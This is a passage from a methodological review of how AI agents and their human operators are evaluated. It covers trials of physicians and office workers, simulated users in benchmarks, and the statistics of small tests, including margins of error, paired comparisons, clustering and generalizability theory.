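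Room to improve explains only part of the difference between the trials. Access to the model closed about an eighth of the gap between physicians without AI and the model alone in the first trial, and about 70% of it in the second. Training could account for the increase, but so could a better model, another year of everyday experience with chatbots, or a greater willingness to follow the AI's advice. Isolating the effect of training would require randomly assigning physicians to training as well as to access.

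The benefit may also depend on experience. In the first trial, physicians who had used the model more than once a month gained 5 points from it, while those who had used it less often lost 0.5. Only 21 physicians were in the more experienced group, and the 5.5-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the effect of experience could be large or zero.

In the second trial, GPT-4o alone also outscored the physicians who used it, by 11.5 points. But according to LUMS, the physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. The best operator would follow the AI in most cases but recognize these and overrule it.

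*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians with unaltered recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

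Training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. It may still have reduced the harm, but this trial had no untrained group for comparison either. The physicians received finished recommendations, so the result concerns their skill at noticing errors and deciding what to accept, not at writing prompts.

### Studies that varied training or support

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave different kinds of training to 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc. in a one-day experiment. Everyone could use Microsoft Copilot, a chat assistant for office work. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of employees to one of two groups, and both groups did a joint task followed by an individual one.

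In the morning group, each pair wrote a plan for using AI in their department, working however they liked. Each person then had standard training in Copilot's features and wrote a response to employees' and customers' concerns about AI. In the afternoon group, each pair had to talk through the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Their training then presented Copilot as a "thought partner" and included practice in refining prompts over several turns.

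On the joint plan, the afternoon pairs averaged 10.7 points out of 22 and the morning pairs 15.6. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 26 afternoon pairs and 4 morning pairs failed to produce a plan. Many pairs could not connect for the call. The AI grader favoured long documents, and the morning pairs wrote more, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 3.3 points. Farach and colleagues note that the gap is much larger than the usual effect of time of day on mental performance. But technical problems or tired instructors in the afternoon could have contributed, and the design cannot separate their effects from that of the procedure.

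Only the individual task bears on training. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22). Two thirds of all documents received full marks, so scores had little room to improve. The afternoon group had a larger share of perfect scores (77% versus 62%), but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing how many scores were perfect. In addition, 55% of the afternoon group and 37% of the morning group submitted nothing, and the afternoon group's lead could disappear if weaker writers were more likely to drop out.

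Even a clear difference on this task would have been hard to attribute to the training, because the afternoon group had just struggled with the video-call procedure. The experiment gives a reason to test such a procedure before requiring staff to use it. It does not provide a good estimate of how "thought partner" training compares with standard training, or any estimate of how either compares with no training.

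Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran a randomised experiment with 179 university students, who spent at least three hours a day for three days learning about language models and then took an exam. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam and the other group 48%. More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20 compared with 9), which makes the comparison less certain.

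Students with more "AI interaction competence", meaning skill in prompting a model and in filtering and verifying its output, gained more from ChatGPT. Neither grades nor prior knowledge had a clear influence on the gain. This fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding that the ability to work with AI is partly separate from the ability to work alone. But the researchers did not assign competence at random, so skilled students may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how they measured competence, because the paper lists it as self-assessed but later describes it as inferred from students' behaviour.

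Anand and Idan randomly assigned different kinds of support to beginners in the ChatGPT group. Those who received a map of the important topics and a suggested order for studying them averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without extra support, and their scores varied less. The evidence for the difference in averages is weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10), as is the evidence that the map helped students with low competence most. Another group had to study for four hours a day instead of three and averaged 37%, so the extra time made no visible difference.

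The topic map shows students what to ask about, which partly makes up for missing subject knowledge, but it doesn't teach them how to use AI. A similar map might also have helped the students learning from books, but none of them received one. Anand and Idan recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in skills such as prompting and checking output, but they did not include this training in their experiment.

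A smaller trial did vary guidance on prompting. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes how researchers randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to study construction engineering with an AI assistant and a structured framework for prompting it, with the assistant alone, or with lecture slides alone. On a later test without AI, students with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides, and students with the assistant alone scored 0.09 higher. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap of 0.77 between the two AI groups has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the framework probably helped. But the test measured what students had learned, and guidance that makes people think harder could improve learning without improving the work they produce with AI.

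Other studies of training lack an untrained comparison group. Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, randomly assigned 107 inexperienced ChatGPT users to learn one of three sets of prompting guidelines and compared their conversations before and after the training. Random assignment allows the guidelines to be compared with one another, but any improvement common to all three groups could be the result of practice.

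*Agentic Education* (2026) reports that 27 learners rated their own skills higher after a course on using Claude Code, an AI agent. Their ratings rose on all ten questions, by 0.5 to 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and beginners reported the largest gains. The study did not measure whether the learners completed more tasks or made fewer mistakes, and confidence can rise without either improvement. METR's developer trials measured work with coding agents, but they varied access to AI rather than training. None of these studies therefore shows how much training improves the results people get from an agent.

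### Simulated users

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model play the user. The model receives a goal, sends requests to the agent and answers its questions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the alternatives as human studies too costly to run on a large scale and automatic benchmarks that leave people out. A simulated user avoids both problems if it behaves enough like a real one.

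In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using 165 shopping and airline tasks from the customer-service test tau-bench. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. The best of so many results is probably inflated by luck, but the overall pattern suggests that simulated customers are easier to serve.

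Differences in the conversations may explain this. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15% of theirs. Simulators also tended to give details such as names and order numbers at once, so the agent had less to find out. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more like theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

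A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of their instructions. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o serving simulated customers in 115 shopping tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

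Seshadri and colleagues then had people from four countries try 18 of these tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was about 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. Results may therefore depend on how people write as well as on their knowledge and training, perhaps because the agent understands some ways of writing less well. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

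On average, simulated customers gave results close to those with real people in this test. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20, so the agent's average with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%. The gaps were larger at particular levels of difficulty. Tasks that the agent had completed in 60% of runs with a simulated customer had a success rate of 39.0% with people, while tasks that it had always failed had a rate of 30.8%. Part of the second gap comes from sorting the tasks by only five runs each. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five about a third of the time, so the agent could sometimes complete some of the tasks that it had failed in every run.

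Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged that the user alone was responsible for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulators. A developer who tests only with simulators may therefore fix the agent's own mistakes but overlook the misunderstandings that arise with real customers.

An inflated score matters less if every agent benefits equally, because the ranking stays the same. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, but that study covered only mathematics tutoring and document writing. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each had people work with a single agent, so their results cannot show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare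 agents first, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check the ranking.

Researchers have begun to build simulated users for coding agents from recordings of real sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026) tested whether four annotators could tell its simulated users from real ones. In each of 312 judgements, an annotator compared a real session with a simulated one, and they picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time. The 95% interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes 50%, so they may have been guessing.

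A simulated user can look real and still react wrongly when an agent does something new. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this with 89 recorded sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. Two versions of an agent repeated each session, the first instructed to do the things the user had disliked and the second to avoid them. If the simulator is faithful, the second version should score higher. The score was the share of the user's goals that the agent met, multiplied by (*r* + 1)/(*s* + 1), where *r* is the number of follow-up messages from the real user and *s* the number from the simulated one. An agent that met 80% of the goals after two simulated follow-up messages, where the real user had sent three, would score 0.8 × 4/3, or 1.07.

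With the *SWE-Together* simulator, the better-behaved agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which is not distinguishable from chance. That simulator follows a script of the user's recorded messages. When the agent left the recorded path, no message fitted, and in 96% of the replays the simulator at least once accepted the work or told the agent to go on. Kim and colleagues built a simulator that tracks what the user wanted and under what conditions. With it, the better-behaved agent won 66.3% of the comparisons (*p* = 0.001). The new simulator also had faults, such as asking for extra work that the real user had never requested in about half of the replays.

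Kim and colleagues also used their simulator to rank five models in one scaffold on 58 tasks. Which model came first depended on how the users gave instructions, for example whether they supplied details at the start or made some requests only when a certain situation arose. This suggests that the operator's effect depends on the model, but the evidence is tentative because each model attempted each task once and the users were simulated. In a separate study, 16 people read simulated replays of their own sessions with three agents, and 14 of them changed how they ranked the agents. The replays were persuasive, but the study did not test whether the new rankings were more accurate.

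According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, a faithful simulator has to reproduce people's expertise, preferences and typical mistakes. Simulating the effect of training would be harder still, because researchers would need experiments with people to learn how trained operators behave differently from untrained ones.

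## What few tasks, runs and operators can show

Agent evaluations are often small. The tau-bench comparison of scaffolds used 15 tasks, CORE-Bench has 39, and some studies of operators had a few dozen participants. Standard formulas give a rough estimate of how much chance could have affected results like these.

### The margin of error on a success rate

Suppose an agent has a true success rate *p* on some large population of tasks, and a test contains *n* of them, picked at random. Count each solved task as 1 and each failure as 0. A single result is then 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is

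*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*. The square root of that is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of such tests give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so 1.96 standard errors is the usual margin of error. The true rate is unknown, so evaluators use the observed score to calculate the standard error. For a score of 60%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24, so with 50 tasks the standard error is 6.9 percentage points and the margin is about 14 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and with 500 tasks it is about 4 points.

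Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a test's questions are picked at random from a larger, unseen population. Benchmark designers rarely pick tasks that way, so the margin of error describes how the score might change with another set of tasks from the same source, not how the agent would do on a different kind of work.

### Very small tests and extreme scores

The formula is unreliable when a test has few tasks or the score is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a test, the estimated standard error is zero, which implies that its true success rate is certain to be 100%. If it solves 19, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%, though a success rate can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known success rates and checked how often the interval contained the true rate.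 With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which includes every true success rate whose own margin of error would reach the observed score. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, because an agent with a true rate of 84% has a margin of error of 16 points on 20 tasks, just enough to reach 100%. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%.

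The other replacement is a Bayesian interval, which initially treats all success rates as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the success rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For a perfect score on 20 tasks, its lower end is also 84%.

The choice of formula matters less for scores near the middle of the range. For 30 out of 50, the simple formula gives 46% to 74% and the Wilson interval 46% to 72%. Bowyer and colleagues give no sample size above which the simple formula is safe, because that depends on the data, and they note that the alternatives perform no worse on large samples.

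### Choice of tasks and run-to-run chance

The margin of error combines two kinds of chance. Another sample of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same agent might have succeeded or failed on different tasks if it had run again. Miller separates them. If an agent runs *k* times on each of *n* tasks, then

variance of the score = (task variance + run variance / *k*) / *n*

Task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task. Run variance measures how much its result on a given task differs from run to run, averaged over the tasks. With one run per task, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate across tasks. More runs per task reduce only the error that run variance causes in the average score, while more tasks reduce the error from both.

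For a score of 60%, suppose that 70% of the total variance of 0.24 belongs to the tasks. The margins would be:

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±11.8 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | ±11.4 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±6.1 points |

Running 250 tasks once each gives about half the margin of error of running 50 tasks five times each. New tasks are therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs than repeats, as long as more tasks are available and a new one takes no more resources to run than a repeat.

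The 70% in this example is an intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance due to differences between tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation by running models 64 times on each question from two tests. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. On GAIA, the correlation for GPT-5 with web search was between 0.63 and 0.77, depending on the difficulty level. On 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight set-ups, some with web search and some without.

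Running an agent many times on the same few questions can still leave its accuracy uncertain. GPT-4o with web search answered 63.5% of FRAMES questions correctly over 3,200 runs, but the 95% interval was 51.7% to 75.4% because the runs covered only 50 questions. Treating the runs as 3,200 independent results would give a margin of error of 1.7 points. One of the paper's formulas wrongly treats runs as independent, but the paper's reported intervals were not calculated that way.

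The correlation is unsuitable for judging how consistent an agent is, though Mustahsan and colleagues also use it that way. On the hardest GAIA questions it rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, which they interpret as greater consistency. But their figures imply that the run variance roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o failed almost every time, scoring 6.6%, so its results varied little between tasks or between runs. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others hardly ever, so the task variance grew even more than the run variance, which raised the correlation.

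More recently, *DeltaScience* (2026) tested agents on 65 research tasks, with five runs of each. The best system, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, scored 61.3 out of 100, with an interval from 51.3 to 70.6. That interval reflects the choice of tasks, and is much wider than one that reflects only random differences between runs on the same 65 tasks.

### How much identical runs differ

Task variance adds no uncertainty when the goal is only to measure how well an agent does on one fixed set of tasks, as when a company checks each new version on the same internal test. Scores still vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation for six configurations (three models, each in two scaffolds). They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at each of two temperature settings, 60,000 runs in all. The standard deviation of a configuration's ten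 scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and every later step depends on the words before it. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (short pieces of text), but then one run searched a single file for the code it needed to change, and the other searched the whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second solved the task.

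Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks in one scaffold at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's theoretical example with true-or-false questions, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The run variance disappears, but the task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is unchanged, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

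Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each system over the full test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. This calculation covers only chance variation between runs, so an improvement on the test's 500 tasks could still disappear on a different 500.

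Variation between runs depends on how many tasks are borderline for the agent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in every run, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on two. More runs would add almost no information, but the choice of tasks still gives the score of about 87% a margin of error of 9 points. *AgentLens* (2026) used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose variation in its coding test. Over five runs, the model had mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

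Task effects cannot cancel out when there is only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six resulting systems 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from a single system typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six systems' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each system put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between scaffolds would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

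A few runs were still useful for getting a better program. Keeping the best of three results, after rejecting any that broke the rules on data use, typically raised the score by 0.0081 over a single run, which is nearly as large as the spread between the six systems.

### Clustered results

The formula for the standard error assumes that results are independent. Results from the same operator usually aren't, because a skilled operator tends to do well on every task. The within-operator correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variance that belongs to differences between operators. If the variance of a single result is *σ*², the average of one operator's results on *m* tasks has a variance of

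*σ*² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *m*)

More tasks shrink the second part but leave *ρ* untouched. Averaging over *g* operators divides the whole expression by *g*. The *gm* results therefore give as much information about the average as this number of independent results:

effective number = *gm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten operators who do 20 tasks each produce 200 results. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so those results are worth about 42 independent ones. At a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is 15 points, compared with 7 for 200 independent results. Doubling the number of tasks per operator raises the effective number only to 45, and no number of tasks can raise it above 10 / 0.2, or 50. Twenty operators who do ten tasks each also produce 200 results, but these are worth about 71 independent ones.

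This calculation assumes that each operator gets different tasks. If all ten do the same 20 tasks, their results are also clustered by task, and the effective number is lower still. The calculation also applies only to an average score. In a comparison of two agents where each operator works with both, the operator's general skill affects both results and largely cancels out.

Tasks can form clusters too. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified often come from the same software project, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this using the results of 129 submissions. The correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04, but the standard deviation of a score on 40 tasks still rose from 7.1 points when Qiu drew the tasks at random from the whole benchmark to 9.0 when he drew 20 from each of two projects. A score on the 40 tasks from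 two projects was about as precise as a score on 26 random tasks.

The loss of precision is much larger when the tasks are near-copies of one another. GSM-Symbolic generates school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in a template. When a small language model answered 100 such problems, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if they came from ten.

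Evaluators can widen their confidence intervals to account for differences between clusters, but they need enough clusters to estimate those differences. Qiu tried to estimate them from each sample by resampling whole projects. With two projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Using a correlation estimated from ten other submissions raised coverage to 94% or 95%. A study with two or three operators has the same problem, and earlier results that could supply an estimate are rarely available.

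### Two systems on the same tasks

A buyer usually wants to know which of two systems is better. If the systems attempt separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If they attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, and a paired comparison removes this shared effect by using the difference in scores on each task.

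Suppose system A solves 300 of 500 tasks (60%) and system B solves 275 (55%). If we treat the results as separate samples, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of 6.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose both systems solve the same 250 tasks, A alone solves another 50, and B alone solves another 25. Comparing the systems task by task then gives a margin of error of 3.4 points, and the gap is statistically significant.

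McNemar's test makes the same comparison using only the 75 tasks that one system passed and the other failed. If A and B were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either system, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 25 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The gain from pairing is often large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) analysed 40 comparisons between language models on question-answering tests. The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions with an unpaired test as with a paired one. In *DeltaScience*, each system's interval extends about 9 or 10 points either way, so many overlap, but paired comparisons still separated 45 of the 55 pairs of systems.

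Comparing two models on the same questions removes the variation due to shared question difficulty but not the chance variation between runs, so repeated runs are more valuable in a comparison than for a single score. In Miller's worked example, two models answer 198 questions, and their per-question success rates have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 points with ten.

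### Tasks that cannot rank the leaders

Tasks that every system solves, or that none solves, cannot help rank the systems because they affect every score equally. Liu and colleagues analyzed SWE-bench Verified submissions and found that the top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks could distinguish between those ten.

The top two systems each solved 396 tasks. They disagreed on only 36, of which each solved 18. Among the top thirty, the median gap between neighbours in the ranking was one task, while the median number of tasks on which they disagreed was 61. With 61 disagreements, a one-task gap means a split of 31 to 30. For a significant result, one system would have to win about 39 of the 61, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. No difference between the 29 neighbouring pairs was significant under McNemar's test, and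 the smallest *p*-value was 0.545.

Removing the uninformative tasks does not help to distinguish systems with adjacent ranks. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on only the 209 tasks that distinguished the top twenty, the range of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7. The test still did not separate any adjacent pair, because it already excluded tasks on which the two systems agreed.

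The benchmark would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to distinguish a typical pair of leading systems that were next to each other in the ranking but not tied. The researchers suggest looking for tasks on which the disagreements favour one system. If one system won 60% of the disagreements, about 900 tasks would be enough.

The problem comes from how close the leaders' scores are, as well as from the number of tasks. On another version of SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours was 42 tasks.

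### What a null result leaves open

A test that finds no significant difference between two systems does not show that they are equal. Among the top thirty systems on SWE-bench Verified, none differs significantly from the next in the ranking. If each pair of neighbours were equal, the first and thirtieth would be equal too, but the first solved 44 more tasks, a significant difference. Of the 435 pairs among the thirty, 194 differ significantly, or 41 after a strict correction for the number of tests.

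To support a claim that two systems perform equally, evaluators must decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. Small tests are rarely precise enough for this. If two systems each solve 60% of separate samples of 50 tasks, the observed difference is zero, with a margin of 19 points either way. Accounting for clusters of related tasks can leave more comparisons undecided. In Kotawala's analysis of the top ten models on a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, there were too few data to reliably detect gaps of the observed size in four of the nine neighbouring pairs, or in six after adjusting for questions on the same subject.

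Even a study with many participants can contain little information when successes are rare. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without chat models. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

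The interval is so wide because only nine people finished, four in one group and five in the other. The variance of the logarithm of such a ratio is roughly the sum of one divided by each group's number of completions, here 1/4 + 1/5. Another hundred participants who all failed would hardly have changed that variance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of a significant result. At the completion rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

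The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks, which included many more successes. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A large reduction is therefore unlikely, but AI may have no effect. The narrower range also depends on a statistical model that assumes AI has similar effects on different tasks, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

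## Generalising to new implementations, tasks and operators

People usually read an evaluation to learn how an agent will perform on cases that were not tested. A company that learns that an agent solved 60% of 50 tasks, for example, wants to know how the agent will do on the company's own work, perhaps in another scaffold and with its own staff. Predicting this from the test results means assuming that the tested cases are representative of the untested ones, but evaluators seldom state this assumption.

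Random sampling would support the premise that the tested cases represent the others, but it requires a population to draw from. A benchmark designer can sometimes collect thousands of candidate tasks and sample from them. Nobody has a comparable list of scaffolds, and researchers usually recruit whichever operators are available. Without a random sample, researchers must argue that the tested cases resemble the others in everything that affects the result.

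### Samples mistaken for populations

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), a critique of experiments on language. An experimenter might show people 20 nouns and 20 verbs and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs. The usual statistical test allowed for differences between people but not between words, as if the 40 words were the whole language. Testing more people could make the result highly significant even if it came from a few unusually easy nouns. Clark recommended tests that treat both the people and the words as samples.

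The same error is easy to make with agents. Suppose two agents have the same average success rate over a large population of tasks, but the gap between their success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Across random samples of 15 tasks, the average gap then has a standard deviation of about 8 points (30/√15). If an evaluator runs each agent 1,000 times on each task, random differences between runs add a margin of error of only about 1 point. Nearly nine times in ten, a test that allows only for those differences will find a significant difference between the agents that is real for the 15 tasks but doesn't hold across the population.

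The forum post *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* describes a milder case. The leaderboard data contain 52,104 runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. Treating all the runs as independent produces confidence intervals half as wide as they should be. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 that the post reports between attempts at a task. With five attempts per task, the formula for clustered results implies that the correct intervals are about 1.7 to 2 times as wide as the naive ones. Even the wider intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and not for variation between scaffolds, which the post also reports. Claude Opus 4.5's score spanned 15 points across four of them.

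### Factors that are rightly held fixed

In 1976, Wike and Church raised two objections to Clark's stricter test that also apply to agent benchmarks. They argued that the test's assumption of random sampling is questionable, because experimenters seldom draw their words at random. They also warned that the test would miss many real effects.

Researchers can treat a factor as fixed when their conclusion covers only the levels they tested. A company that will use only Claude Code does not need to generalise to other scaffolds. In a study that compares trained with untrained operators, training is fixed because the question concerns only those two conditions, but the operators in each group are still a sample.

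Whether to treat a factor as fixed therefore depends on the intended conclusion and cannot be determined from the data. Clark identified the error of treating a factor as fixed in the calculation and then generalising beyond the tested levels in the conclusion.

### Generalizability theory

Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory, a method for such problems, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). They developed it for measurements of people, where a score can depend on the questions, the examiner and the day. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the theory to AI evaluation.

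The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, such as the model. The conditions that could have been different, such as tasks and scaffolds, are called facets. For each facet, the researcher states which population the conclusion should cover. A model's universe score is its average score over all the tasks and scaffolds in those populations. Nobody can observe the universe score directly, so the researcher uses the test score to estimate it.

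To split the results into parts, Hardy and colleagues write the log-odds that a model solves a task in a scaffold as an overall average plus effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. The residual combines chance with any effect specific to one combination of model, task and scaffold. Each kind of effect has its own variance.

Systems' test scores vary more than their real abilities do. Suppose ten systems attempt the same 50 tasks once each, and their scores have a variance of 0.006, or a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Subtracting each system's average and each task's average from the individual results leaves a variance of 0.20. Because each score is an average over 50 tasks, this remaining variance adds 0.20/50, or 0.004, to the variance of the scores. The real differences between systems therefore have a variance of 0.002, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points.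 The generalizability coefficient is 0.002/0.006, or 0.33.

When each agent attempts each task only once, the leftover variance combines chance with real differences in which tasks suit each agent. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that only repeated runs can separate the two. Ranking agents does not require separating them, because adding tasks reduces the error from both.

The last step predicts how reliable a planned test would be. If every model attempts the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, the coefficient for ranking models is

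V(model) / [V(model) + V(model×task)/*t* + V(model×scaffold)/*s* + V(residual)/(*t* × *s*)]

where V stands for variance:

- V(model) is the variance of the models' universe scores, the real differences that the ranking should reflect.
- V(model×task) measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them. Averaging over *t* tasks divides it by *t*.
- V(model×scaffold) measures how much models differ in which scaffolds suit them. Averaging over *s* scaffolds divides it by *s*.
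- V(residual) applies to each combination of task and scaffold separately, so averaging divides it by *t* × *s*.

Task difficulty and average scaffold quality do not appear, because they shift every model's log-odds equally and leave the ranking unchanged. This holds only if all the models are tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds.

### The ceiling on adding tasks

As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms divided by *t* disappear, and the coefficient approaches

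V(model) / [V(model) + V(model×scaffold)/*s*]

Adding tasks cannot raise it further, because each new task repeats the same pairings of models and scaffolds. In an invented example, the variances are 4 for models, 20 for model×task, 2 for model×scaffold and 60 for the residual.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 |
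| 50 | 4 | 0.77 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.89 |

In this example, adding a second scaffold is worth as much as adding infinitely many tasks in the first.

If a company will use only the tested scaffold, a model's fit with that scaffold counts as a real difference between models, so V(model×scaffold) moves into the numerator. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the coefficient becomes (4 + 2)/(4 + 2 + 1.6), or 0.79. The same results therefore have a reliability of 0.79 for ranking models within this scaffold and 0.53 for ranking them in general.

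### Rankings of systems and of models

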